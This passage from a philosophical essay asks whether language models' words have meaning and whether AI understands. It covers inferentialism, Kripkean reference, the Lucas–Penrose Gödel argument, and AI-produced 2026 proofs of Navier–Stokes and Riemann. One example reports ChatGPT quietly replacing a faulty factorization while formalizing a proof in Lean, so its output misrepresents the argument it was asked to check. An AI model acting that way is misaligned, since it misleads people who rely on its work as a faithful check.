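| "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" | Pittsburgh, Princeton | Princeton, Denver |

Next, we reinterpret "is west of" so that it is true of exactly the three ordered pairs in the last column. All three sentences remain true, and the false ones remain false. For example, "Princeton is west of Denver" is now about Denver and Pittsburgh, and that pair isn't in the column. Longer sentences built with "not", "and" and "every" also keep their truth values, which depend on those of the simple ones. If we reinterpret "east" to match, every good inference stays good. So we can't determine from the inferences whether "Pittsburgh" names Pittsburgh or Princeton.

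We can also reinterpret words using natural relations. Suppose we swap only the names of Denver and Princeton, and take "west" to mean east and "east" to mean west. Every sentence again keeps its truth value, and east and west are both natural relations. Hofstadter's hyphens allowed two readings in the same way. So the objection that nobody would use "west" for an artificial relation doesn't rule out every alternative. It has more force in a rich language, where such neat alternatives are rarer, but it still relies on which relations are natural in the world, and not on inference alone.

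The argument does not show that the words mean nothing, and it does not affect "and" and "not". It may also matter less in mathematics, since many philosophers think that all there is to know about numbers is how they are related. It also does not show that a machine needs much contact with the world. Once "is west of" has its usual meaning, all three sentences are true only if the names refer to their usual places. A few examples of real colours probably helped the models in the same way.

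### Perception, action and commitment

As Millière and Buckner point out, Block's own theory required concepts to mediate between what a system senses and what it does, and language models don't sense or do anything in a straightforward way. Many models now take in images and operate other software, which meets part of this requirement. Millière and Buckner also raise the possibility that a model's learned correlations only imitate the inferences that give concepts their meaning.

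Brandom also required that a speaker commit herself to what she states. In his view, she must give reasons for a statement if others ask, accept what follows from it, and withdraw it if they refute it. Other speakers keep track of her commitments.

Within one conversation, a language model gives reasons when asked and often withdraws a statement that turns out to be wrong. But the same model can defend the opposite view in another conversation at the same moment, and it may have no record of either conversation the next day, so it's hard to say who or what is committed to either view. If a model gives bad advice, people usually hold its developer or user responsible, which was also Boghossian's reason for denying that machines make inferences.

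Brandom thought that commitments exist because people treat one another as having them. If so, whether models can make commitments might be partly up to us, though being annoyed with a model would not be enough to count as treating it as committed.

### Names and their histories

The second theory, externalism, starts from how names refer. In lectures published as *Naming and Necessity* in 1980, Saul Kripke argued that a name does not necessarily refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs about its bearer. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate his point with a logic student called Luke. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." In fact Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his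 only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel.

Kripke's explanation was that people pass names on in chains. Parents name a baby and use the name with their friends, who use it with others. Someone at the far end of the chain can refer to the person the parents named while knowing almost nothing about them. But if ants happened to trace Luke's sentence in the sand, it wouldn't be about anyone.

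Putnam made a similar point about ordinary words by imagining a Twin Earth, where the stuff in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have made the same inferences with the word "water", but their words would have referred to different substances. Much as in the permutation argument, the inferences don't settle what the word refers to, and here the word's history does.

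Suppose a language model learns the sentence about Peano and repeats it. Skeptics argue that the model received only strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that people wrote those strings about Peano, and that Luke doesn't need to know that history for his words to refer. They think that whether the model's words refer depends on whether it belongs to a community of speakers. They leave that question open, but say that a chatbot seems much more like Luke than like the ants.

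The final example is Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns English entirely through a screen. If he writes about Peano, most of us would say that he refers to Peano. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that isolation from the world rules out reference. But Izzy is a person who wants things, such as to get out, so the example doesn't show that a language model belongs to the linguistic community.

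*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Cappelen and Dever, says that reference of this kind does not depend on how a neural network calculates with a symbol. Externalists can therefore accept Searle's premise that syntax isn't enough for semantics and still hold that a model's words have meanings because of their history. That doesn't support the claim that logical competence is sufficient for intelligence, because if a person gives a theorem prover premises about Socrates, its conclusion is about Socrates too, however badly it reasons in general.

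### Whether the chain needs intentions

Kripke added a condition that could exclude machines. When someone learns a name, he thought, they must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If he called his pet aardvark "Napoleon", the name would no longer refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, build a short argument on a requirement of this kind:

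1. A language model's output has literal meaning only if the model has certain intentions.
2. Language models can't plausibly have those intentions.
3. So their output is meaningless.

Some externalists dispute the second premise. Mandelkern and Linzen observe that children refer to things without thinking about reference or speech communities, so the intention needed to refer must be very undemanding, and a model might have it.

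Others deny that a speaker must intend to use a name as earlier speakers did. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that language models have no intentions. He argues that Kripke requires this intention only to ensure that people keep using a name as others did before them, and that developers achieve the same effect by building models to use words as their training texts do. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that this connects a model to the chains through which people pass on names, but still finds meaning in its output because of what its designers intended.

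*Reference without intentions in large language models* (Pepp, 2025) drops the intention condition altogether. Millière and Buckner report that, on this account, repeating a name mechanically can be enough to pass it on, as cases of involuntary reference suggest. They also describe the philosopher Emma Borg's proposal that a model's sentences get their ordinary meanings through deference to the linguistic community, though the model lacks the original intentionality that conscious understanding requires.

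Koch persuasively explains the purpose of Kripke's condition. However, training ensures only that a model uses names in sentences similar to those it was trained on, and his opponents dispute whether this preserves the names' reference. Pepp's account avoids this difficulty, but it seems to allow that a parrot taught to say "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon. That may be acceptable, as long as we don't treat it as evidence that the parrot knows anything about him.

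Inherited reference also works better for some words than for others. A chain leads from the name "Peano" back to Peano, but the reference of "I" and "here" depends on who says them and where. No chain through the training text can determine what they refer to in a model's answer.

### New sentences and new names

A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare is about Shakespeare, even if the wind blew the page into the machine. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call the photocopy's meaning derivative because it depends on what the biographer meant. They ask how a language model's output could have derivative meaning when nobody has written the same sentence before.

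A program that copies single words at random from a library might, by a fluke, produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald think each word would keep its meaning, but the whole would not be a meaningful sentence, because only luck connected the words. Another program might take that sentence from a book and replace the name, producing "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false, but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

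A sentence can be grammatical and still make no sense, as in "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." On this view, a language model nearly always writes intelligible text because it was trained on intelligible text, and it would write gibberish if it were trained on gibberish. This explains how its new sentences can be meaningful without crediting the model with any beliefs or intentions.

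Names that a model makes up are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever used it for him, so the model can't have inherited the reference from earlier users.

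They consider four groups of people who might have supplied it:

- The people who rated the model's answers. But models without such training can probably do the task too.
- The model's creators. But two teams might build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's model produced meaningful text.
- The user. But the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random process had generated the prompt.
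- The reader, as Cappelen and Dever suggest. But a reader can also make sense of a sentence that the wind has blown in the sand.

Lederman and Mahowald find the last suggestion the most promising, but they think it is simpler to say that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. Interpretationism, a theory associated with Dennett, holds that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. So anyone who gives this theory some credence should take new names as some evidence that language models have intentions.

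Koch allows for a more modest explanation, that a model could introduce a name by describing its bearer. But the description of Marion Starlight doesn't clearly single anyone out. Robespierre's ally Saint-Just also sat on the Committee and was guillotined the same day. If the name definitely refers to Robespierre, something besides the description must make it do so. The model's answers to further questions would be evidence of whom the name refers to, though they might also show that it refers to no one in particular.

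### Titus's case against understanding

These accounts are mostly about words. Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, asks instead whether the model understands them. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. A system understands meanings only if those meanings help to explain why it works as it does.
2. In text that people write, which words occur together is closely correlated with what the words mean.
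3. A system that tracked only how words occur together could therefore produce text that looks meaningful.
4. This is the simpler explanation of what language models do.
5. So we shouldn't credit them with understanding.

Titus distinguishes between carrying information and having the function of carrying it. The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age, but the tree doesn't use that information. In Word2Vec, an early system that represented words as vectors, the step from "Switzerland" to "Swiss" was similar to the step from "Cambodia" to "Cambodian", so the vectors carried information about nationality. She thinks that similarities in where the words occur explain this, and that we don't need to say the system represented nationality.

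People who read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. One researcher found that the same word-vector systems gave this answer too, and argued that people might reason in a similar way. Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's often occur near the word "feminist", so the systems didn't need to know what a feminist is.

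An inferentialist might answer that understanding words is just using them in the right patterns. Titus objects that this would mean human understanding involves much less than it seems to. When people judge whether Linda is a typical feminist, they are thinking about feminists, not about the word "feminist".

Her explanation is convincing for Word2Vec, but its simplicity is a weaker reason to accept it for current models. Almost anything a system learned from text, including a general method for solving problems, could count as tracking how words occur together, so this description may not rule out much. She also cited the poor quality of many machine-written summaries, which have since improved considerably.

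Titus says what would count against her view. Researchers would have to find states inside a model that correspond to meanings, change them, and show that meanings predict the results better than word statistics do. She discusses one experiment of this kind, on the model BERT. But researchers had further trained that version on hand-labelled sentences to detect the structure in question, so the experiment provides little evidence about what models learn from predicting text.

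### Meaningful output without an understanding speaker

Titus could be right about understanding even if the externalists are right about words. The accounts differ over whether a model's words can have meaning if the model doesn't understand them.

| Account | Where meaning comes from | Meaningful output without understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Inferentialism and conceptual role semantics | Inferences, along with perception and action for Block and commitments for Brandom | Not from the model's own inferences, since mastering them is understanding |
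| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | The right intentions | No, because output without those intentions is meaningless |
| Koch, Pepp and Borg | The history of the words | Yes |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Words and intelligibility passed on from human text | Yes, though new names may require intentions |
| Cappelen and Dever | How readers would understand the words | Yes |

Searle could accept inherited reference, because it resembles what he called derived intentionality, the kind a road sign has. But Luke's word "Peano" also gets its reference from other people, and nobody concludes that Luke has only derived intentionality. People normally borrow reference, so borrowing it doesn't show that a machine lacks understanding. It doesn't show that a machine understands, either. If a model writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, its sentence can be about Peano, and false, even if nothing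 in the machine understands who Peano was or what incompleteness is.

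## Gödel's theorem and the claim that understanding outruns formal systems

In his incompleteness theorem of 1931, Gödel proved that formal systems of arithmetic always leave some statements undecided. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas, and later Roger Penrose, argued that people can see that some of these statements are true, so human understanding of mathematics goes beyond any formal system, and therefore beyond any machine. Searle allowed that a program might give all the right answers without understanding them. If Lucas and Penrose are right, no program could even give all the answers that a human mathematician can.

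### The theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states the first theorem in its modern form. A formal system F leaves at least one sentence of its own language undecided, meaning that F proves neither the sentence nor its negation, if it meets three conditions:

- F is consistent, so it never proves both a sentence and its negation.
- A mechanical procedure can determine whether any given string is an axiom of F. A machine can then list F's theorems one by one.
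- F contains enough arithmetic. Seven simple axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication are sufficient.

This doesn't conflict with Gödel's earlier completeness theorem, that every valid first-order argument has a derivation. The undecided sentence doesn't follow from F's axioms, because it is true under some interpretations that satisfy them and false under others.

Gödel's theorem applies only to formal systems that meet certain conditions. There is a complete system for arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, and another for Euclidean geometry. The theorem also doesn't produce a truth that is unprovable in every system. One can always add the undecided sentence to the system as an axiom, although the stronger system will then have an undecided sentence of its own.

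### How to build the sentence

Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every derivation. Checking a derivation then becomes a calculation that can be carried out in F. Gödel could therefore write "the sentence with number x is provable in F" as a formula of arithmetic, Prov(x).

The next task is to construct a sentence about its own provability. Let diag(n) be the number of the sentence formed by replacing the variable in formula number n with n.

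1. Take the formula "the sentence with number diag(x) is not provable in F".
2. This formula has a number. Suppose it is 5,000, though a real one would be far larger.
3. Put 5,000 in place of x, which gives "the sentence with number diag(5,000) is not provable in F". Call this sentence G.
4. By definition, diag(5,000) is the number of the sentence that results from putting 5,000 into formula 5,000. That sentence is G.

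So F can prove

G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝)

where ⌜G⌝ is G's number. People often paraphrase G as "I am not provable in F", although strictly F proves only that the two sides are both true or both false.

Suppose F proves G. F can prove by calculation that the derivation exists, so it also proves Prov(⌜G⌝), and from that ¬G, which makes F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is therefore true. To show that F doesn't prove ¬G either, we need a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence that F can neither prove nor disprove as long as F is consistent.

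### The argument against mechanism

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded that mechanism, the view that minds are machines, is false. Penrose defended a similar conclusion in books published in 1989 and 1994. The basic argument is:

1. Suppose a formal system F captures my mathematical ability, so that F proves exactly the arithmetical sentences that I can see to be true.
2. F is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, so it has a Gödel sentence G, which it can't prove.
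3. I can see that G is true.
4. So F doesn't capture my ability after all.
5. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system, so none of them captures it.

An engineer could give the machine its Gödel sentence, G, as a new axiom, but Lucas pointed out that the improved machine would have a new Gödel sentence. A machine with a rule for adding Gödel sentences forever would have one too. Turing had written in 1950 that outdoing one machine in this way is a "petty triumph", since nobody can outdo all machines at once. Lucas answered that he only had to outdo whichever machine someone put forward as a model of the mind, which would be enough for his argument if he could do it every time.

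If the argument succeeded, it would show that mathematicians recognise truths by some means other than computation, which Penrose called understanding. It would follow that a system that reasons perfectly from fixed axioms couldn't do everything a mathematician does, but not that the system lacks intelligence. Lucas himself wrote that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior, and he admitted that the question the machine can't answer is "rather niggling". Someone who holds that logical competence is sufficient for intelligence can accept that machines and people have different abilities and still call both intelligent.

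### Whether F is consistent

The standard objection, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, is that I can't simply see that G is true. I can see only that *if F is consistent*, G is true. F can prove that too:

F ⊢ Con(F) → G

Here "F ⊢" means "F proves", and Con(F) is the arithmetical sentence that no number codes a derivation of 0 = 1 in F. If F also proved Con(F), it could derive G by modus ponens, so a consistent F can't prove Con(F). This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So to outdo F, Lucas would have to be able to tell that F is consistent.

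People can't always tell whether a formal system is consistent, even when they know it well. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness theorem might not apply to a system Church had devised. Two other logicians later proved that this system was inconsistent. If Church couldn't tell with his own system, it is hard to believe that anyone could tell with one as complicated as a human brain.

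Lucas recognized the difficulty and replied that people can give informal arguments for their own consistency, that they must assume it if they are to think at all, and that they can resolve to remove any contradictions they find. But resolving to remove contradictions doesn't guarantee that none are left, and a machine can assume its own consistency just as people do.

Another reply is the Whiteley sentence, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence," which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* lists among the main objections. Everyone else can see that the sentence is true if Lucas is consistent, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. Nobody would conclude from this that other people have a kind of understanding that Lucas lacks.

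*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) uses similar reasoning for a more modest purpose. It assumes that an AI system never makes a false claim and that people trust it not to. People can then work out the answers to some questions on which the system must abstain. The assumption that people trust the system provides the premise about consistency that Lucas couldn't justify. The paper explicitly does not claim that people can outdo every AI system.

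Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues instead that a system can prove its own consistency. He accepts Gödel's theorem but thinks that Con(F), the claim that no number codes a derivation of 0 = 1 in F, is too strong a way to express consistency. On some interpretations of Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, this claim also covers infinite numbers that don't code any real derivation. Artemov therefore replaces Con(F) with a separate statement for each ordinary number n, that n doesn't code a derivation of 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic proves each of these statements, and it also proves that a certain computable procedure always finds the proof. Artemov counts this as a proof of consistency, and says it dismantles Lucas and Penrose's argument and removes a supposed barrier to AI systems that verify themselves.

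If Artemov is right, Lucas was wrong to say that a consistent machine can't establish its own consistency. But Artemov's method adds no new theorems to Peano arithmetic, which still can't prove G. To conclude that all the separate statements are true, and not just provable, one also has to trust what Peano arithmetic proves. Putnam's objection to Lucas is stronger, and it doesn't depend on a new definition of consistency.

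### Not knowing which machine one is

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one. That person could then be sure that they are consistent and still not recognise their own Gödel sentence, because they wouldn't know which formal system describes them.

Penrose thought that we would recognise F as sound if someone showed it to us, because its axioms would be things we believe and we would hardly rely on rules that seemed dubious. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replied that a program that simulates a brain needn't look anything like a list of axioms and rules. It might take in a statement, run for a long time and output yes or no. There would be an equivalent system of axioms and rules, but a single rule might be as complicated as the whole program, so nobody could tell by inspection whether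 it was valid. The same argument applies to neural networks.

Penrose (1996) answered that he was concerned with the methods mathematicians share, not with any one person's private algorithm. He also found it far-fetched that evolution would have given our ancestors an algorithm that could handle advanced set theory, which they had no use for, and thought it more likely that evolution favoured a general, non-computational ability to understand. However, a general ability to learn might be computational. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI systems that learn have helped to solve major open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. These systems learned from human mathematics, which our ancestors couldn't do, so they don't show how evolution produced mathematicians. But they make it less far-fetched that a general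 learning procedure could lead to advanced mathematics.

### Penrose's second argument

Penrose's 1994 book also contains an argument that doesn't require anyone to inspect F. In simplified form, it runs:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures all my methods of mathematical proof.
2. I know that my methods are sound. So if I am F, then F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F".
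3. So, on this supposition, I can see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. But on this supposition I have only the resources of F′, which is a contradiction.
6. So I am not F.

Chalmers thought this argument was much better than the earlier ones, but he blamed the contradiction on the assumption that I know I am sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction even if I am not a machine. Suppose a sentence H is true exactly when I don't believe H. If I am certain that I am sound, I can reason that I don't believe H, since believing it would make it false. But then H is true, so I come to believe it, which makes it false. We can avoid this contradiction by giving up certainty about our own soundness, but not by denying that we are machines.

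Penrose replied that a reasoner can safely trust itself if it makes claims only about whether particular computations ever stop. Gödel sentences are equivalent to claims of this kind, but H generally isn't. This is a reasonable answer to Chalmers's example, but Penrose's argument also uses the statement "I am F", which doesn't seem to be a claim about whether a computation stops. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro argues that the reasoning seems to need unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which make its premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions on these notions either break the argument or require assumptions that a mechanist could reject.

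The logician Solomon Feferman was a more sympathetic critic. He considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but wrote in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction. He found many technical errors in Penrose's book but thought Penrose could correct them without changing his case.

Penrose thought that people recognise a system as sound by understanding what its symbols are about and seeing that its axioms are true. One of Feferman's objections was that logicians can sometimes show that if a simpler system is consistent, a more complex one is too, without settling what the more complex one is about. They still need a reason to trust the simpler system, and understanding what it is about may be that reason. But this gives understanding a weaker role than Penrose wanted, and it doesn't imply that understanding can't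 be computational.

Feferman agreed with Penrose that mathematicians don't find proofs by mechanically generating derivations until the right one turns up. They use heuristics, insight and inspiration, and he thought machines couldn't share the understanding this takes. His description of mathematicians is surely right, but the Logic Theorist didn't generate derivations that way either, and neither do language models. So the description distinguishes mathematicians from exhaustive search, but not from every kind of program.

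### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas and Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he concluded only that at least one of two things must be true:

- the human mind "infinitely surpasses the power of any finite machine"; or
- there are "absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems", meaning questions about whole-number solutions to equations that no human being could ever answer.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses any machine, because he thought human reason would be irrational if it asked questions it couldn't answer. The idea is that if a machine captured everything people can prove in arithmetic, its Gödel sentence would give rise to a question that people couldn't answer. He recognised that this was a philosophical conviction and that his theorem was also compatible with mechanism. His reason isn't very strong, since limited minds could easily think of questions that are too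 hard for them.

Feferman quotes the logician George Boolos's warning that even the disjunction is less clear than it looks. It isn't obvious what it means to say that the human mind is a finite machine, or how a machine would have to represent a mind.

### Machines that make mistakes

Gödel's theorem applies to consistent systems, but mathematicians make mistakes, and Turing seems to have thought this was enough to escape the argument. If a machine's statements sometimes contradict each other, the set of all its statements is inconsistent and has no unprovable Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they withdraw when they notice them, and that a "fallible but self-correcting machine would still be subject to Goedel's results".

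A computer program can end up right about the Gödel sentence of every consistent formal system. A system's Gödel sentence, G, is equivalent to a statement that no number has a certain property, namely that of coding a derivation of G in that system, and a computer can check any particular number for that property. One such program starts by accepting every statement of this form, works through the numbers from zero, and withdraws a statement when it finds a counterexample. It accepts false statements at first, but it eventually withdraws each of them and never withdraws a true one. The Gödel sentence of a consistent system is true, so the program never withdraws it. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out, because no mechanical procedure can list exactly the statements that the program will never withdraw, so they aren't the theorems of any formal system.

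This program doesn't understand arithmetic, and it can never determine which of its remaining claims are final. It is a poor model of a mathematician, but it shows that a machine can get Gödel sentences right in the long run without any understanding.

Language models also make mistakes. A model may notice an error in a proof it has started and try something else, and it may give opposite answers in two conversations. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) contrasts programs based on formal systems with people, who find proofs "without guarantees". Language models are more like people in this respect.

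*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies Gödel's theorem to a language model, assuming that the weights are fixed and that the model always chooses the most probable token. The input then completely determines the output, and the paper infers that the model never contradicts itself within a single run. This doesn't follow, because a program that always prints "2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 ≠ 4" is also deterministic.

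A consistent formal system could describe the arithmetic a computer performs when it runs a language model. Its theorems would be about which outputs the computer produces, and they needn't include the mathematical claims in those outputs. The language model might therefore still be able to assert the system's Gödel sentence.

A language model that accepts only what Lean has checked is closer to the machine Lucas described. If Lean's axioms are consistent, there is a Gödel sentence that neither the model nor a mathematician who follows the same rule can establish.

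## Machine-made proofs and mathematical understanding

Lucas and Penrose argued about theorems that no machine could prove. In 2026, machines proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and proof assistants checked every step. Since the derivations are not in doubt, mathematics is a good place to look for the difference between deriving a result and understanding it.

Whether a proof helps people understand why a theorem is true is a separate question from whether the machine that found it understood anything. A mathematician who understands a theorem perfectly may write an unreadable proof of it, and a computer-generated proof may give its reader an insight that the computer never had.

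### Poincaré's machine and the four-colour theorem

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré imagined a machine that took in assumptions and put out theorems, like the legendary machine in Chicago that turned live pigs into hams and sausages. As Gamburd (2026) recalls in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Poincaré saw one good use for such a machine, which was to test whether a list of axioms was complete. Because it has no intuition, it couldn't fill a gap with an unstated assumption. But he thought that to understand a theory, a person must know why a line of reasoning was chosen as well as that it is valid.

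In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 configurations and had a computer check them all. Haken said that the computer could print every step, perhaps on 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether an argument that no mathematician had surveyed in full was still a proof.

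Both questions have fairly easy answers in this case. Appel and Haken devised the strategy themselves, so people understood why it was enough to check those configurations, although the checking explained little. The computer only did tedious work they had specified, so there was no reason to credit it with understanding maps. The proofs of 2026 are harder to judge because machines also devised much of the strategy.

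### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, the main one is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and f any outside force, such as stirring. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

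On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the motion of a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force. Its energy stays finite throughout, but it forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, and the speed in the vortex becomes infinite. This establishes statement C in the Clay Institute's official formulation, and also statement D, the version for motion that repeats in space. Because the proof relies on an outside force, it doesn't show that a fluid can break down without one.

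One can see roughly where the difficulty lay by rearranging the equation:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∆u

Given a motion u and a pressure p, this formula gives the force needed to produce them. As the vortex speeds up, the terms on the right become enormous. For most motions the force would become infinite too, which would prove nothing interesting. OpenAI's system found a motion for which the terms cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

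The group that found it had about 10,000 agents, which are copies of a language model that work by themselves and exchange messages. They finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched its first agents, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean. The paper has 166 pages and the Lean code 616,000 lines. OpenAI's researchers chose the problems and passed useful ideas from one group of agents to another. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes.

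Gamburd, writing soon after the announcement, knew of nobody who had publicly said they had read all 166 pages, and nobody seems to have said so since. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of the paper with the Lean code. They accept that the code proves the theorem and do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they found that the code doesn't follow the paper's argument. In one place, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, whereas the code needs m + 5 because it adds up a different series. Elsewhere, the paper and the code give different bounds on the effect of pressure and prove them differently.

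They show why such mismatches matter with a much easier theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. ChatGPT used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead, and Lean accepted the result. The Lean proof did establish the theorem, but anyone who took it as a check of the original argument would have been misled.

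The Navier–Stokes result has two proofs. Lean has checked one, which hardly anyone could read. People who want to know why the theorem is true have to study the other, which Lean has not checked.

Proofs made with AI can be easier to follow than this. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used AI to prove a related result about fluids without viscosity. Gamburd reports that Buckmaster explained its main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao by telephone in half an hour. But in the same month Alpöge released a paper of nearly 100 pages, written with Anthropic's model Claude, on a problem about six-dimensional spheres. Quanta Magazine quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid calling the paper "so poorly written".

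### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, again made with Claude. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which controls how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject.

Alpöge released no paper, only Lean code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, puts it at 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code that people had ever written. The next day the organisations behind Lean and its main library, mathlib, confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, explains that their checks answered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier:

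- Does the formal statement match the ordinary one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem that it states?
- Does it exploit a bug in the part of Lean that checks proofs?

These are the right questions for finding out whether the hypothesis is true, but someone could answer all four without learning anything about why it is true.

Landymore gives the length of a written version of the proof as 60,000 pages, which would take a mathematician reading ten pages a day more than sixteen years to read. Alpöge had first said that it would run to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this was a joke. He also wrote that most of the proof is probably "unnecessary in the end", so it may contain a much shorter one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that extracting the ideas would take years.

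Some people already have a rough idea of how the proof works. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge had also guided Claude for months rather than just giving it the problem. But people can know which theories a proof uses without understanding why they lead to the result.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

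Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration that he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had signed three days after OpenAI's announcement. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. Their complaint was that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. Their argument goes roughly like this:

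1. The main goal of research mathematics is understanding.
2. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new understanding, because it took new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed, simplified and taught.
3. AI companies can now produce solutions without waiting for any of this to happen.
4. So a solved problem is no longer a sure sign that anyone understands more.

This is a good argument about people, but it doesn't settle whether the machine understands. The declaration even mentions "AI-conceived ideas", though it says mathematicians would have to develop these ideas before the ideas could become fully alive.

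The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede observe in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because they can in principle check the proof themselves. They argue that a proof can serve this purpose only if mathematicians can grasp it and share it with one another. Ordinary proofs meet this condition despite their gaps and small mistakes, but a derivation that nobody can follow does not.

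An obvious reply is that anyone with a large enough computer can run the Lean checker. Several groups independently did so for the Riemann proof, so they didn't have to take Alpöge's word for it. They did have to trust the checker, but this seems no worse than trusting a telescope, and probably safer than trusting a tired referee. Intelligible arguments aren't always reliable. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released a human-written, 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it.

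A checker therefore gives people a good reason to believe that a theorem is true. De Toffoli and Duede have a stronger argument if their point is that mathematicians want more than this. Gamburd distinguishes certification, which makes a result certain, from demonstration, which shows someone why it holds. The Clay Institute writes on its Navier–Stokes page that a proof would bring "not only certitude, but also understanding". It matters less whether we call 17 million lines of Lean a "proof" of the Riemann hypothesis, because in either case people would know that it is true but not yet why.

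### Whether standards of understanding change

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will become less convincing over time. In his reply, published in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that people's idea of understanding has changed before. Geometers once proved things by construction, and later mathematicians accepted algebra, numerical methods and computer-assisted proofs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians also use theorems every day whose proofs they have never studied.

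Gamburd anticipated the last point. He compares an ordinary unread proof to a promissory note, because any trained person could redeem it by reading the proof. He thinks a proof nobody could read would be more like an article of faith.

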